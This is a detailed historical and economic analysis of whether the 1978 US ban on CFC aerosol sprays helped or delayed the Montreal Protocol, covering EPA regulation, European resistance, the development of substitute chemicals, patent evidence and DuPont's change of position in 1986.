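In his Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Reagan made a massive environmental mistake. Trump is repeating it, only worse*, Eugene Linden blames the change of government. He argues that the world was moving toward a united response to CFCs when the 1980 election intervened, and writes that Gorsuch dismissed the danger as an "unsubstantiated scare story". This account is too simple, since Britain and France were resisting controls well before the election, and the European workshop behind the 10 percent estimate met a few days before Reagan took office. But Gorsuch's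 EPA clearly had little interest in the issue, regardless of the forecasts.

New procedures also made further rules harder to issue. Soon after taking office, Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of every major new regulation. According to Rowlands, no study at the time compared the damage from CFCs with the cost of limiting them. Some EPA studies resorted to counting side benefits that were easier to price, such as not replacing plastics damaged by ultraviolet light. The costs of regulation were easier to estimate than the benefits, and more alarming during a recession. Research for the EPA between 1978 and 1982 found potential substitutes for only a third of CFC uses.

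The ban may have contributed to this result by making further regulation harder to justify on cost, which has little to do with urgency. It had already made the cheapest cuts in CFC use, so any rule proposed in 1981 would have done worse in a cost-benefit test than one that also covered sprays. If sprays had still been legal, though, Gorsuch's EPA would probably have left them legal rather than issue the broader rule.

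### Britain and France

Britain and France, two of the largest European producers, offer a rough comparison because neither banned CFC sprays in this period. If bans made governments and the public complacent, concern should have held up better there than in the United States.

The ban did not reduce urgency in the United States. In April 1980, with the ban fully in force, the United States announced that it would seek a limit on all CFC production. In 1978 the British Aerosol Manufacturers Association had said there was "no hazard in waiting" for firmer scientific conclusions, and Imperial Chemical Industries, Europe's largest CFC producer, had seen no need for what it called a panic ban. Rowlands quotes both and also cites a January 1979 account in which British and French officials at an international meeting dismissed the experts' consensus by referring to unpublished "new developments".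 In December 1979, a month after the Academy's 16.5 percent estimate, a British minister told Parliament that the European Community had no plans beyond its capacity freeze and its 30 percent cut in spray use, although ministers would review the matter by mid-1981 (Hansard 1979).

The comparison is limited because Britain and France had never been as worried as the United States, so they had less concern to lose. They also had more at stake in sprays, which accounted for 73 percent of the European Community's sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1976, compared with 48 percent of American sales. Still, the comparison shows that governments could remain unconcerned in the early 1980s without having banned anything.

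Countries with bans were, if anything, more willing to go further. Norway hosted the Oslo meeting, where Canada welcomed the American production limit and agreed to consider one of its own. This does not prove that bans increase concern, because the countries that cared most about ozone were also the most likely to ban sprays. But it is hard to find a government that became complacent because it had banned them.

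British experience also provides one piece of evidence that the ban reduced urgency. Because CFC sprays were still on sale in Britain, Friends of the Earth could organize a boycott of them in 1988, and Rowlands thinks the boycott helped to change the British government's position. American campaigners had already used that tactic in the 1970s and could not repeat it after the ban. However, CFC sprays had been on sale in Britain throughout the previous decade without prompting much public pressure, and the boycott came after the Montreal Protocol.

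### Whether a treaty needed an aroused public

Even if the ban made Americans less concerned, this would have delayed a treaty only if their concern affected the outcome. Dialogue Earth argues that it did not. In a US poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about it. Yet the United States had signed the Montreal Protocol a few months earlier and ratified it a few months later. Dialogue Earth also cites a study of 36 policies by Paul Burstein of the University of Washington, who found that Congress acted in line with public support only half the time.

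The poll is good evidence that the United States could accept binding limits without ozone being a top public priority. It can't establish much about the ban's effect, because it was taken once, nearly nine years after the last stage of the ban took effect, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. A problem ranked fourteenth can also still worry many people, and the treaty had already been signed, which may have reassured some respondents.

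Other writers give the public a larger role. Morrisette, in *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, counts rising public concern among the sources of the Montreal Protocol, and Rowlands calls public pressure one of the treaty's catalysts. Both views are compatible with the poll if the change in concern after 1985 mattered, rather than how ozone depletion ranked among other problems.

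On this reading, weak public interest between 1981 and 1985 could have caused some delay, and the ban might be partly responsible. But Americans could still respond when new evidence appeared. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the image of a "hole" drew public and media attention in a way that a gradual decline never could have. Rowlands lists three pictures that the media used to explain the danger: a map of Antarctica with a crater over it, a person with skin cancer, and a spray can.

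## Whether the ban produced the substitutes a treaty needed

Even a government alarmed by the ozone hole had to know what would replace CFCs before it could promise to cut them. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were on sale before the 1978 ban, and the ban spread their use. For most refrigeration, foams and solvents, the chemical industry had promising candidates by 1980 but few finished products, and it completed their development only when international limits were coming. Writers who disagree about whether "substitutes" existed before the Montreal Protocol are often talking about different uses of CFCs.

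### Spray cans without CFCs

A propellant has to push out the contents of a can at a steady pressure until the can is empty. The usual mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 did this because it was liquid under pressure, and more of the liquid evaporated as the can emptied. Propane, butane and similar hydrocarbons behave in much the same way. Compressed carbon dioxide also works, but its pressure drops with use and the spray weakens. Mechanical pumps need no propellant, though they usually give a coarser spray.

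The main drawback of hydrocarbons is that they burn. According to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, almost any replacement for CFCs involved a trade-off. A company that filled cans with butane had to protect its factory against explosions and often had to change the product's recipe. Fire risk probably explains some of the exemptions from the ban, such as those for electrical cleaning and aircraft maintenance sprays.

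None of these methods was new in 1978. When the CPSC and the other agencies proposed the phase-out in May 1977, they expected it to affect only a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the United States each year. Most of the rest already used other propellants. As the first stage took effect, the EPA told consumers they might not notice a difference, because many manufacturers had already switched.

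The ban did not produce a new propellant, but it may have made the existing ones cheaper. Rowlands, citing an interview with an official of the British Aerosol Manufacturers Association, reports that American experience had further reduced the cost of substitute propellants by 1986. For sprays, this is good evidence that the ban helped, because the same association had argued against restrictions in 1978.

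Hydrocarbons could not replace CFCs in every spray. As late as 1990, EPA's *Reduction of CFC usage in US exempted and excluded aerosols* concluded that completely replacing CFCs in the exempt products would require newer chemicals that industry was still developing.

### What the change cost

In October 1984 the consulting firm ICF completed a study for the EPA on the economics of giving up CFC propellants in the United States between 1970 and 1980. It covered market changes as well as regulation, and discussed how far the analysis applied to other countries. Rowlands cites ICF to support his points that the boycott and the 1974–75 recession had sped up the development of alternatives and that the switch did little damage to the economy. He also quotes Cynthia Pollock Shea of the Worldwatch Institute, who wrote in 1988 that hydrocarbons were cheaper than CFCs and had saved the US economy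 $165 million in 1983 alone.

Shea's figure is plausible, since it falls within the range of consumer savings the EPA predicted before the ban. But the saving presumably came from the whole switch to hydrocarbons, including by companies that changed before any federal rule, so the ban was not responsible for all of it.

The low cost of the aerosol ban also did not disprove the most alarming forecasts of the 1970s. In a study cited by Rowlands, the US Department of Commerce warned that a near-total ban on CFCs from 1978 could cost billions of dollars and affect millions of workers. It expected layoffs or reduced hours for more than 466,000 people in refrigeration alone. The government banned only the uses that were cheapest to replace, so the results could not show what replacing the rest would cost.

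The economist Peter Bohm, in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*, thought other countries might well follow the United States, since the harm to consumers and employment appeared modest. Most did not. One reason is that the savings from hydrocarbons went to the companies that filled the cans and to their customers, while the losses fell on the companies that made CFCs. European CFC factories were running at only about two-thirds of capacity, according to Rowlands. British exports of the chemicals were worth £70 million in 1975, so a British minister concerned about the trade balance had a reason to resist a ban even though Americans were paying less for deodorant.

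### Refrigerants, foams and solvents around 1980

A refrigerant is harder to replace than a propellant. It has to circulate for years inside a sealed machine, boiling and condensing at the right temperatures without corroding the parts or poisoning anyone if it leaks. Chemists therefore looked for molecules that resembled CFCs but contained less chlorine.

CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon. HCFCs mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, so they do much less damage to ozone, and HFCs have no chlorine to release. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, but it could not simply replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 in their existing uses.

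The most important candidate was HFC-134a, which could replace CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. According to Pielke, DuPont identified it as a replacement in 1976 and patented a manufacturing process in 1980. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Rowlands reports that in Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) spent £5 million and also patented some HFC-134a technology.

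At the start of the 1980s, companies were only beginning to test substitutes for CFCs for toxicity and environmental effects, and none of the substitutes could be made as cheaply as CFC-11 or CFC-12. Maxwell and Briscoe write that all the replacements DuPont's scientists had identified by the late 1970s proved either too toxic or too costly.

CFC users could cut some emissions without any new chemical. In *Flexible Urethane Foams and Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz and Quinn (1980) of the RAND Corporation studied the soft foam used in cushions. Some manufacturers already used methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, and wider use of it could probably halve the industry's CFC emissions. Capturing and reusing the CFCs might cut emissions as much, but nobody had firmly proved that it worked.

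*Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) examined about 100 ways to reduce emissions from uses other than aerosol sprays, including substitutes, recycling and better working practices. Nine looked feasible without serious economic effects nationwide, and together they could cut emissions by about a third.

This may be the source of Rowlands's figure that a third of CFC uses had potential substitutes, but the two claims differ. If a third of emissions could be eliminated at little cost, the other two-thirds might still have had expensive or unfinished substitutes. Either way, research for the EPA gave the agency no basis in 1982 for promising that the country could do without CFCs.

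*Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981) estimated that holding American production at its 1980 level would cost the economy at most $342 million over the decade, or $275 million if users started saving CFCs early. By Shea's figure, the switch to hydrocarbons saved about half of that $342 million in a single year. A freeze would have cost the companies that used CFCs much more than the economy as a whole, because higher prices would have transferred money from them and their customers to others.

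### Why the research stopped and started again

Substitutes could compete only if CFC prices rose, which CFC users feared. Estimates of the substitutes' price ranged from about two to ten times that of CFCs. Nobody would pay that much for a refrigerant while CFC-12 was legal and plentiful. A limit on total production would have made CFCs scarcer and more expensive every year as demand grew, until some customers found the new chemicals worth buying.

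The aerosol ban left CFC producers with excess capacity, which held prices down. Maxwell and Briscoe show that inflation-adjusted CFC prices then stayed flat for more than a decade. If anything, the ban probably made it harder for a new refrigerant to compete, although the consumer boycott of aerosols had already begun to reduce demand for CFCs.

While companies expected the EPA to regulate other uses too, they could treat research on substitutes as an investment in a future market. That expectation disappeared with the new administration in 1981, and both DuPont and ICI dropped their programs. ICI's chief executive later told a House of Commons committee that to continue would have meant working "in a complete commercial vacuum". Donald Strobach, the director of DuPont's environmental division, gave a similar explanation: "if no one will buy it, what good is it?" Rowlands quotes both remarks.

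These explanations suited the companies because they put the responsibility on governments and customers, but the companies' actions were consistent with them. Early in 1986, with the EPA reconsidering controls and treaty talks under way, DuPont acknowledged that it could make substitutes for refrigeration and other uses if it had enough incentive. It revived its research program the same year. Falkner reports that after the treaty, spending on the program rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, compared with an average of about $14 million a year in the late 1970s. Inflation accounts for part of that increase.

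The work then went quickly. In March 1988 companies said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Six months later, the newspaper's *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported that DuPont would start commercial production of its CFC-12 replacement in Texas in 1990.

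The earlier pause was therefore damaging. Chemical companies usually needed seven to ten years to bring a new product to market, according to a *New Scientist* article that Rowlands quotes. Counted from 1976, that schedule might have put HFC-134a on sale between 1983 and 1986, before governments had agreed on any limits. A treaty might then have been easier to reach, or stricter.

Companies researched substitutes when the EPA seemed likely to regulate refrigerants, foams and solvents, stopped when that became unlikely, and resumed when wider limits seemed possible again. The spray ban cannot explain this pattern, because it was in force the whole time. Companies were responding to the threat of rules on uses other than sprays.

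The ban could still have contributed in two ways. It may well have made the threat of wider rules more believable in 1979 and 1980, as DeSombre's argument implies, but that belief did not last beyond a change of president. Research from the years around the ban also gave DuPont and ICI a head start in 1986. But DuPont identified HFC-134a in the same year that the agencies first announced a phase-out, which suggests that the scientific alarm and the prospect of regulation were enough to start the search without the ban.

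The ban may also have come too fast for the chemical industry to benefit. Maxwell and Briscoe write that sprays changed too quickly for DuPont to sell a less harmful propellant of its own. Sales to a large spray market could have paid for the first factories to make the new chemicals. But even with more time, customers who could buy cheap hydrocarbons would probably not have paid several times the price of CFCs for a new propellant.

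### Regulation and invention waiting for each other

Regulation and substitutes each depended on the other, which Litfin calls a chicken-and-egg situation in the passage that Pielke quotes. Between 1981 and 1985, companies and governments each waited, reasonably, for the other to act.

A company needs a law, or a strong expectation of one, before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on new factories, while a government only needs to believe that the substitute will arrive in time. For sprays, neither had to wait for the other, because consumers could already buy the alternative. For refrigerants, DuPont's statement in 1986 that it could make substitutes gave governments something to rely on before the product existed.

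Pielke stresses the work on substitutes in the 1970s and thinks it made DuPont's support for regulation unsurprising, whereas Benedick places the race for substitutes after the treaty. They disagree partly about what counts as having a substitute. In 1986 DuPont had a molecule and a patented process, but no factory and no completed safety tests.

In Falkner's view, companies' technical choices after 1987 shaped the later rules as much as the rules forced companies to innovate. Falkner notes that the original treaty did not restrict HCFCs, so companies in the United States and Europe expanded their production of HCFC-22. DuPont invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. European governments, apart from France, later pressed for earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted.

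### Patents and papers before and after 1987

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), was the first statistical test of whether the innovation followed the treaty. Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs in foams, refrigeration and solvents. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for their names, and found at least one of them in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

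An increase after 1987 could reflect growth in chemical research generally. To allow for this, Dugoua compared the 14 substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which are also industrial chemicals and appear in similar kinds of patents but have nothing to do with ozone. Of these, she chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She then subtracted the change in their counts after 1987 from the change for the substitutes, a method called difference-in-differences.

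As a check, she also used a synthetic control, which compared the substitutes, as a group, with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match them as closely as possible before the treaty. The increases were smaller with this method, but still large.

| Measure | Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | Extra per year after the treaty, relative to the pollutants | Increase | Increase by synthetic control |
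|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 5.4 | 21 (1988–92) | Almost 400 percent | About 135 percent |
| Scientific articles | 2.2 | 13 (1988–95) | About 580 percent | About 180 percent |

The methods' estimates differ so widely that the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower estimate means that patents more than doubled.

Dugoua tested two other explanations. If companies had finished their substitutes earlier and kept them secret, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, before a rival did. But patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If consumer pressure had driven the research, patents should have risen most for chemicals used in consumer goods, but they rose by a similar amount for chemicals with no such uses.

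The timing still leaves some doubt about the treaty's own role, because research takes time to produce a patent. Dugoua cites an estimate that patents for energy-saving technology followed a change in energy prices by 3.7 years on average. Some of the patents filed in 1989 could therefore have come from programs that began in 1986, when companies expected limits but governments had not yet agreed on them. She also notes that her estimate covers everything that followed the signature, including ratification, the stricter targets of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that put them into effect. In the same period, scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which may have encouraged research independently of the treaty. The results support the broad conclusion that most of the measurable innovation came with binding international limits or the expectation of them.

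Dugoua calls the early spray bans "zero-cost unilateral moves" that needed little research, and concludes from the low counts before 1987 that they did not stimulate work on the 14 substitutes. She is probably right, but her evidence here is weaker than her evidence on the treaty. Her patent data start in 1976, when the phase-out was announced and DuPont was already looking for substitutes, so they include no period before the ozone controversy. She also has no comparison group for the ban.

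Patent counts can also miss the importance of a single discovery. DuPont's 1980 process for HFC-134a, the chemical that later became the main refrigerant in car air conditioning, counts the same as any minor improvement. A count based on 14 molecules would also miss some of the most successful replacements, which were not new chemicals of this type. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how electronics companies stopped using CFC-113 by cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or by changing their production so that the boards needed no cleaning.

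### What a halving of CFCs required

The Montreal Protocol did not require a substitute for every use of CFCs. What a country needed to halve its CFCs by 1998 depended on how it used them.

Spray propellants still accounted for 45 percent of CFC use in Europe in 1988, compared with 4 percent in the United States, according to figures in Rowlands. A European country with that average share could achieve most of a 50 percent cut by replacing CFC propellants, as Americans had done a decade earlier, with alternatives that were cheap and well tested. Dugoua adds that recycling and more careful use could cut CFC use further at low cost everywhere. The US ban had therefore helped to prove the main technology Europe needed to meet the first treaty.

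The United States had almost no aerosol use of CFCs left to cut, and the ban had provided very little evidence about whether CFCs could be replaced in their remaining uses. When American officials signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, HFC-134a was still years from commercial production, and thirteen CFC producers were still months from starting joint toxicity tests.

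## Whether the ban turned US industry towards global controls

In September 1986 the American companies that made and used CFCs endorsed an international limit on them. Six years earlier they had founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to stop the EPA from setting a limit at home. Those who think the aerosol ban helped bring about a treaty attribute this change to the ban. They argue that it took away a large part of DuPont's market while its European rivals kept theirs, so DuPont had less to lose from global rules and a reason to want them.

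### The market that American producers lost

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities bought mainly on price. The loss of spray sales left American factories partly idle, so a producer that raised prices risked losing customers to a rival. As a result, prices only kept pace with inflation for over a decade. DuPont gave its largest customers substantial discounts and cut its manufacturing costs, but its profits did not recover. Meanwhile, ICI and the French producer Atochem went on selling CFCs to European spray manufacturers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

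Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, draws on a Harvard Business School case study and gives a bleaker account of prices. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, and inflation-adjusted list prices fell by 20 percent. The two accounts may not conflict, because Maxwell and Briscoe use the average value of what producers sold, while list prices are what producers ask.

Smith's profit figures fit the commercial argument less well. DuPont's CFC business earned 1.6 percent of sales after tax from 1974 to 1979 and slightly more, 3 percent, in the early 1980s, when the ban was fully in force. The cost cutting probably explains the improvement. Smith also describes low margins and significant overcapacity in the industry before anyone worried about ozone. If that is right, the ban worsened a business that was already poor.

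European firms also did not take DuPont's American customers. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies made them near their buyers, and American spray manufacturers had switched to hydrocarbons and pumps. The American share of the world market fell because the American market shrank. DuPont kept selling CFCs for sprays in other countries, so it would have lost some sales under a European spray ban without regaining any.

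### How much of the loss the ban caused

The estimate of 20 percent seems too high for the ban alone. American spray emissions eventually fell by about 485 million pounds a year, or about 27 percent of world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974. But EPA figures for 1977 show that the ban can account for at most about 275 million pounds of that fall, or about 15 percent of 1974 world output.

DuPont's losses followed a similar pattern. After Johnson Wax and other large companies announced in 1975 that they would give up CFC propellants, as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business was at risk, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Smith estimates that the eventual loss was a third. DuPont might not have lost all the sales at risk, but the comparison suggests that it would have lost a large part of its spray business even without a federal rule.

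World CFC-11 output also fell before the ban. UNEP recorded a 15 percent drop, from 815 million pounds in 1974 to 692 million in 1975. In 1979, the first full year of the American restrictions, output fell by 6 percent. The table combines reported world sales, in thousands of tonnes, from UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002).

| Year | Sprays | All other uses | Total |
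|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 432 | 318 | 751 |
| 1978 | 307 | 374 | 681 |
| 1980 | 243 | 397 | 640 |
| 1982 | 208 | 391 | 599 |
| 1984 | 219 | 476 | 694 |
| 1986 | 224 | 524 | 749 |

World sales of CFCs for aerosol sprays fell by 224,000 tonnes between 1976 and 1982. More than half of that fall came by the end of 1978, when the first American restriction was less than three months old. The figures include cuts in West Germany and elsewhere, and some American companies were already preparing for the ban. Still, consumers' shift away from CFC sprays would have left DuPont with idle factories even without the ban, which probably about doubled the loss of sales.

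### Why a company might want its rivals regulated

If the United States alone limited how much CFC its factories could make, CFCs would become more expensive there, and American makers of refrigerators and circuit boards would pay more than their foreign competitors. Some would lose sales, and so would the companies that supply them with CFCs. If every country adopted the same limit, prices would rise everywhere and no country's manufacturers would gain an advantage. A company may therefore oppose all limits for as long as it can, then ask for global ones when it decides that it cannot avoid a national one. In an interview that Rowlands quotes, Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, described the fear that some companies would face restrictions while others were "free to continue producing CFCs".

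DuPont's second possible reason was the price of substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Each would require complex manufacturing and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. An American limit would have created some demand for substitutes at home, but foreign manufacturers would have kept using cheap CFCs, and Americans could have imported their products. With limits in every country, DuPont could spread its investment over a world market where few companies had the skill to compete.

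Most consumers would barely notice the higher price of CFC substitutes. If the CFC in a refrigerator cost one dollar, for example, a substitute would add four to nine dollars to a machine that sold for several hundred. Redesigning equipment was the bigger expense, so companies that used CFCs mainly wanted time to introduce the new chemicals along with new models.

Neither reason applies well to the spray ban. American companies that filled spray cans with hydrocarbons paid less for propellant than European companies that still used CFCs, so they had no extra cost to impose on their rivals. A worldwide spray ban would also have created little demand for DuPont's expensive new refrigerants. Rowlands suggests that such a ban could have opened export markets for American alternatives, which may be true of pumps and filling equipment. But the theory that regulated firms want equal rules abroad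 fits limits on refrigerants, foams and solvents much better, and the United States had threatened those limits but not imposed them.

### Eight years of resistance

Lost sales and poor profits do not seem to have been enough to make DuPont want global limits. By about 1980 it had lost most of its American spray sales, prices were flat and its chemists had identified possible substitutes, yet it spent the next several years fighting further controls. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, records that in 1979 the company was still insisting that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected".

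DuPont also invested as if it expected to sell CFCs for a long time. In the early 1980s, Smith reports, it cut research spending in the CFC division to less than a third of the company's average. It began making its own raw materials and improved its factories to become the lowest-cost American producer, and it intended to continue even if other companies left the business. This fits the hindrance view, which holds that after losing one market, DuPont would work harder to keep the others.

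DuPont argued between 1980 and 1986 that any further controls should be international. Its experience of the ban may have led it to prefer global rules, as Smith believes. But the argument was also a convenient way to resist the EPA, because governments were far from agreeing on international limits. Industry's support for the Vienna Convention is similarly ambiguous, because the Convention did not limit anyone's CFCs. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, credits pressure from private companies with overcoming opposition inside the State Department to signing it. American companies therefore preferred international rules to national ones well before 1986, but they did not accept a limit until that year.

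DuPont explained the delay in a position statement circulated in September 1986. The company said that world CFC output had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, and that this "lack of growth", together with the slow pace at which scientists expected any ozone loss, had persuaded it that there was time for more research. Sales figures support the claim about growth. Total sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by a fifth between 1976 and 1982, then returned almost exactly to their 1976 level in 1986, the year DuPont changed its mind.

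This explanation counts against the ban, since DuPont named the American phase-out of CFC sprays as one cause of the decline in world output. By contributing to that decline, the ban helped give DuPont a reason to wait. The company had an interest in making its earlier position look reasonable, and it might have found other grounds for delay without the ban. But the EPA gave a similar explanation of why the problem had seemed less urgent to officials.

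### The reversal of 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a systematic review of how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer. Steed was the CFC division's environmental manager and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding world production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

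DuPont did not announce this at once. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs, and waited for the Alliance to speak first. On 16 September, Richard Barnett, the Alliance's chairman, announced support for a "reasonable global limit" on the growth of CFCs. DuPont's own statement went out with a letter dated 26 September. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, wrote that it would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions and that DuPont supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention for that purpose.

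The order of the announcements suggests that DuPont did not break with other American companies in 1986, although Falkner writes that it "single-handedly" broke the industry's united front and Smith that it abandoned its partners in the Alliance. DuPont did break with the European producers. Its quarrel with American CFC users came in March 1988, when it announced without them that it would stop making CFCs.

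DuPont's statement of September 1986 contains the best contemporary evidence for the commercial argument. The company wrote that "significant trade and economic equity questions" meant that only cooperation among countries would be effective, and it wanted any new American rules to be consistent with an international agreement. It did not mention its lost sales, but it noted that other CFC-producing countries had responded to the ozone theory in the 1970s "generally less severely" than the United States, or not at all.

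The treaty eventually required much more than a limit on growth. In September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman told reporters that the treaty did not need to impose cuts, because CFCs posed "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* also reports her estimate that substitutes were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe find that DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA pushed for 10.

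This caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that DuPont supported a treaty mainly to sell substitutes. A company eager for that market would have asked for deep cuts and spent heavily on research. Smith finds that even after 1986 DuPont spent less than half its normal share of sales on developing substitutes, and reached the company average only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe reply, in effect, that a freeze would have been enough to start the move to substitutes, because customers in growing markets would not stay with a chemical whose supply could not grow. DuPont probably saw this possibility, but its behavior in 1986 looks more like an attempt to avoid something worse.

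### The threat of new American rules

DuPont had good reason to expect new rules at home. The NRDC's 1984 lawsuit was now producing deadlines. In the suit, the NRDC argued that the EPA had to regulate because the agency had called CFC emissions "a significant and increasing threat to human health" in its October 1980 notice.

The Alliance thought the case important enough to join as a defendant in March 1985. The EPA and the NRDC settled that December. On 17 May 1986, a federal judge ordered the agency to propose rules, or explain why none were needed, by May 1987 and to make a final decision by November 1987. The court later moved these deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988.

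The order did not require the EPA to limit CFCs. State Department lawyers explained in a July 1986 memorandum that the agency could still decide to do nothing, and that the courts would overturn that decision only if it was arbitrary. But a year later, the lawyers advised that a decision to take no action would not survive in court, because the government had already put on record that continued CFC use carried a large risk (Colson and Kennedy 1987, *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*).

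The companies reached a similar conclusion sooner. In the summer of 1986 the EPA said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and Fay believed strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. Members of Congress had also proposed laws to restrict CFCs. According to Rowlands, American companies now had to choose between new rules for the United States alone and new rules for all the main producers, rather than between more regulation and none.

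Officials in Washington reasoned the same way. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute, show that in 1987 the State Department warned of "unilateral U.S. controls" if the treaty talks failed. The department feared that the courts would force the EPA to impose cuts that hurt American companies and did not apply to their foreign rivals.

The threat of regulation explains the timing of industry's shift much better than the ban does. The ban was in force throughout DuPont's resistance, but the court order came one month before the company's review and four months before the Alliance's announcement. The threat's legal basis was the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 and the EPA's 1980 notice, so the NRDC could have brought the same case without the ban.

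The ban and the threat of further regulation are harder to separate politically. A government that had decided in 1978 not to restrict sprays until other countries acted might not have published the 1980 notice, which obliged it to regulate at home. Without the notice, the NRDC would have had a weaker case. In that sense, the ban and the threat both came from officials willing to act before anyone had confirmed the theory.

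The ban may also have made American companies more afraid of further American-only rules. By 1986 they had already seen their government restrict CFCs on its own once, and the large European producers decline to follow. Smith considers this experience important to DuPont's outlook. That is plausible but hard to verify, because DuPont had also faced the threat of American-only rules in 1980, when it fought an EPA proposal that came to nothing. But in 1986 it faced a court deadline and an EPA that wanted to act.

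The threat of unilateral US rules made American companies want a treaty, but rules already in force, like the 1978 ban, would have given other countries less reason to join one. In late 1987 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, warned that if the agency imposed the treaty's limits independently, some other nations might decide that they did not need to join (the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

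A comparison with ICI also fits the view that American regulation made the difference. Both companies had studied substitutes in the 1970s and then stopped, and European factories had idle capacity too. But ICI faced neither a spray ban nor a court deadline at home, and it accepted substantial limits only in 1987. A comparison of two companies cannot show whether the spray ban or the later threat of regulation mattered more.

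### Skin cancer, reputation and new science

Rowlands also points to companies' fear of lawsuits. In 1986 a draft EPA study predicted a significant increase in skin cancer if CFC emissions continued unchecked. Company representatives knew that smokers were beginning to sue cigarette makers, and wondered whether skin cancer patients might one day sue them. Rowlands's example of such a case, a $5 billion claim by flight attendants against tobacco companies, dates from 1991, so it cannot show how seriously DuPont took the risk in 1986.

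Even a small risk could matter to DuPont because it earned so little from CFCs. They brought in about $600 million a year, or 2 percent of the company's sales. At the 3 percent margin that Smith reports for the early 1980s, they earned about $18 million after tax. One successful lawsuit, or a boycott of DuPont's other products, could have cost more than that. Rowlands also mentions rumors that senior management took the issue away from the CFC division after scientists discovered the ozone hole. Executives responsible for the whole company would have had less reason to protect such a small business. The aerosol ban and the boycott before it contributed to this only by making the CFC business smaller.

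DuPont and the Alliance gave science as their public reason. Barnett cited new NASA estimates and the unexplained losses over Antarctica. A DuPont spokesman also pointed to the Antarctic losses, according to a December 1986 newsletter item by Peter Montague. But DuPont did not mention Antarctica in its own statement. It said that measurements showed no lasting change in total ozone worldwide over 20 years, and that emissions at the time posed no immediate danger. It based its argument on growth, saying that every model predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times that level, and that nobody could say what rate of growth was safe.

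The renewed growth in CFC use was therefore central to DuPont's scientific case. That growth was also good for business, so the company's recommendation of a limit is more credible as a response to the science. But production had been growing since 1983, and DuPont began its systematic review only in June 1986, just after the court set its deadlines. The science and the legal threat probably reinforced each other, since a court would judge any EPA decision against the scientific record.

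DuPont's commercial motive still helps explain why it could accept a limit at little cost and why it preferred a treaty to American rules. The ban contributed to this by shrinking a business that was already weak. But the commercial motive does not explain why DuPont resisted for so long or why it stopped resisting in 1986.

### The suspicion of secret substitutes

European producers were suspicious of the American change of position. According to Benedick, some had long believed that the United States was using the ozone scare as cover for its commercial interests. They now thought that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them in Europe. In a reply quoted by Rowlands, Benedick said the suspicion was unfounded, since DuPont had admitted in 1986, "to the dismay of environmentalists", that it had stopped its research on substitutes in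 1981.

Benedick's answer is convincing on the question of a secret program. DuPont had also published its findings on possible substitutes in 1980, so its rivals knew which chemicals it was considering. In September 1986 DuPont estimated that it would need about five years to introduce them in volume, because of toxicity tests, new factories and changes to customers' equipment. It later planned to start commercial production in 1990, a little ahead of this estimate but much later than one would expect if it had had a finished product in 1986.

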